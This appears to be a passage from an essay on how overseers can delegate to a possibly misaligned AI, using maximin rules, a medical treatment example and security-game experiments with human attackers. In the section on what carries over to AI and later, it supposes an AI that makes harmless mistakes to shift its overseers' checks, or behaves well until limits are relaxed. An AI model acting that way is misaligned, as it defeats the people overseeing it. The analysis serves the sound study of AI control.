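| Weight on the worst case | Lower limit on a patient's chance of benefiting | Score if all goes well (900 patients) | Score if all goes badly |
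|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | +400 | −400 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | +229 | −112 |
| 0.625 | 0.33 | +150 | −50 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | +51 | −9 |
| 0.9 or more | AI shut out | 0 | 0 |

A maximin designer puts all the weight on the worst case and therefore delegates nothing to the AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Friend or Foe* (2025), points out that this weight can also be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned. On that reading, the maximin designer acts as though misalignment were certain. If the probability were really 1% and the data could identify every patient who would benefit, full delegation would score 0.99 × 400 − 0.01 × 400 = 392 on average, all of which the maximin designer forgoes.

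*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that people routinely delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs, and considers when an AI is aligned enough for a given context. That seems the right question if the overseer has reasonable probabilities, which may be hard to get if a misaligned AI can recognise tests and behave well in them.

The frontier is useful even to an overseer who has no such probabilities. For example, an overseer who can tolerate losing 50 points can choose the design with the highest best-case score, here 150, among those that never lose more than 50. This guarantees a minimum score, though not necessarily the highest minimum possible.

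### How delegation spreads

With several groups of patients, the designer also decides which groups to delegate. Fudenberg and Liang's example has three age groups.

| Age group | Share whom the treatment helps | Designer delegates if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

As the designer accepts more downside risk, they delegate first in the group whose success rate is closest to 1/2, then in groups whose rates are further from 1/2. They also loosen the data limits in groups where they already delegate.

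The order follows from how well the designer can protect each group. The lower limit on a patient's chance of benefiting can't exceed the group's average. In the youngest group, the designer can raise this limit almost to 4/9, which makes even a misaligned AI's choices not much worse than a coin toss. In the oldest group, the limit can't exceed 1/10, so in the worst case every ten treatments lose at least eight points.

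### Security games with human attackers

Security games provide evidence about how worst-case planning works against people. A defender with too few guards commits to a random patrol plan, and an attacker observes the plan and then picks a target. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling patrols with software based on these games. Security games are usually not zero-sum, because a target that matters a lot to the defender may be worth little to the attacker.

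The airport's software assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested this assumption in experiments where 218 people chose which of eight doors to attack, with three guards protecting the doors. In one game, the plan designed for a rational attacker was expected to earn the defender an average of 0.39 points. But no more than 20% of the time did people choose the door that the plan predicted, and the defender averaged −2.19 even when people knew the exact probability of a guard at each door. The maximin plan for the same game guaranteed the defender an average of at least −1.63, whichever door people chose.

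A third kind of plan models the attacker's mistakes. In the quantal response model, people usually pick good options but sometimes pick worse ones, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If attacking target i gives the attacker an expected payoff of Uᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

e^(λUᵢ) / Σₖ e^(λUₖ).

When λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target. At λ = 0.76, a value fitted to earlier experiments, an attacker is about 2.1 times as likely to choose a given target as one worth one point less.

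Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, compared the three kinds of plan in seven games, with at least 80 people facing each plan. The table gives the defender's average scores, calculated from their published data. The last column shows the defender's expected score if everyone attacked the gate that was worst for the defender.

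| What the defender assumes | Seven games, against people | First game, against people | First game, worst gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfectly rational attacker | −1.23 | −1.59 | −4.02 |
| The worst case (maximin) | −1.08 | −0.55 | −0.64 |
| An attacker who makes mistakes (λ = 0.76) | −0.14 | +0.21 | −2.48 |

In the first game, several gates were almost equally attractive to a rational attacker. The plan for such an attacker assumed that people would choose whichever of these gates was best for the defender, but 36% chose a gate that was guarded only 7% of the time.

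The quantal response plan beat maximin by a statistically significant margin in all seven games. Maximin did worse because it spread the guards so that the defender would lose about the same amount from an attack on any gate, including gates that people rarely attacked. But it generally had the best worst case. In the first game, against an attacker who wanted only to hurt the defender, the quantal response planner would lose 2.48 points on average and the maximin planner would lose 0.64.

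Yang and colleagues also tested a compromise called Cobra, which plans for the worst case only among targets that are nearly the best for the attacker. In one game, Cobra left a target unguarded because attacking it would earn the attacker just one point. About 14% of people attacked it anyway, and the defender lost six points each time.

### What carries over to AI

The experiments suggest that an overseer shouldn't rely on an AI choosing perfectly in its own interests. This matters most when the AI's aims differ from the overseer's without being exactly opposed, because a mistake by the AI can then hurt both sides. In a zero-sum game, the defender's best plan against a rational attacker is also the maximin plan, and Pita and colleagues note that any mistake by the attacker can only help the defender.

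The error model that did well against people is much harder to apply to language models. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) fitted quantal response models to four open-weight language models and to people, using 144 small games. Three of the models responded to differences in payoff about twice as strongly as people did. The fourth, a reasoning model, responded about as strongly as people but chose the action recommended by game theory much more often.

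Ferraz and colleagues also compared one model before and after instruction training. The two versions made almost the same choices, but an internal signal of the payoffs helped predict the choice only in the instruction-trained version. A good fit to a model's past choices may therefore be weak evidence of how it will choose in a new kind of situation.

Other studies point the same way. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found that language models use human rules of thumb, but apply them more rigidly than people do and respond less when the game changes. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) concludes from earlier research that language models have no single stable pattern of strategic behaviour, because their choices vary with the game, the model, the wording of the prompt and what they know about opponents. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning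 in LLMs* (2026) estimates λ for language models but does not compare it with human estimates, partly because the models may learn during the game.

An AI could also exploit an error model. The people in the patrol experiments had no reason to mislead the planners, but an AI that knew its overseers were studying its mistakes could make harmless ones until the overseers moved their checks elsewhere. And as AIs improve, they may make too few mistakes for a plan based on an error model to gain much. Overseers who use an error model should therefore calculate what happens if it is wrong, as the last column of the table does for patrols.

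### Possibilities outside the overseer's model

A worst-case rule protects only against the possibilities the overseer has included. In the medical example, a misaligned AI can pick the wrong patients, but it can't treat more than its quota, falsify the results or persuade doctors to give it wider powers. The designer also has to know how much the AI can learn from the data. If ordinary clinical notes let the AI identify 150 patients whom the treatment is certain to harm, the worst case is −150 instead of −50.

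Fudenberg and Liang let the designer choose any information limits, and leave to future work which limits real data can satisfy. They also consider only one round of decisions. Over many rounds, a designer could learn from the results whether to trust the AI, but a misaligned AI might behave well until the designer relaxed the limits.

Maximin becomes more restrictive as overseers add possibilities to the model. Suppose every rule that allows people to use the AI leaves some conceivable way for it to cause a loss of a million, while the worst result without the AI is a loss of 100. Maximin then forbids all use, whether the probability of the disaster is one in ten or one in a billion, and however much good the AI would do. Harsanyi's objection about the flight to Chicago applies here, because the overseer doesn't know whether the AI is an opponent that would seek out the worst case.

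If doing without the AI could also lead to a loss of a million, perhaps from a disease that the AI would have helped to cure, every option has the same worst case and maximin doesn't favour any of them. For maximin to be useful, overseers have to leave out some possibilities, and it is hard to see how they could choose which ones without judging how likely each one is.
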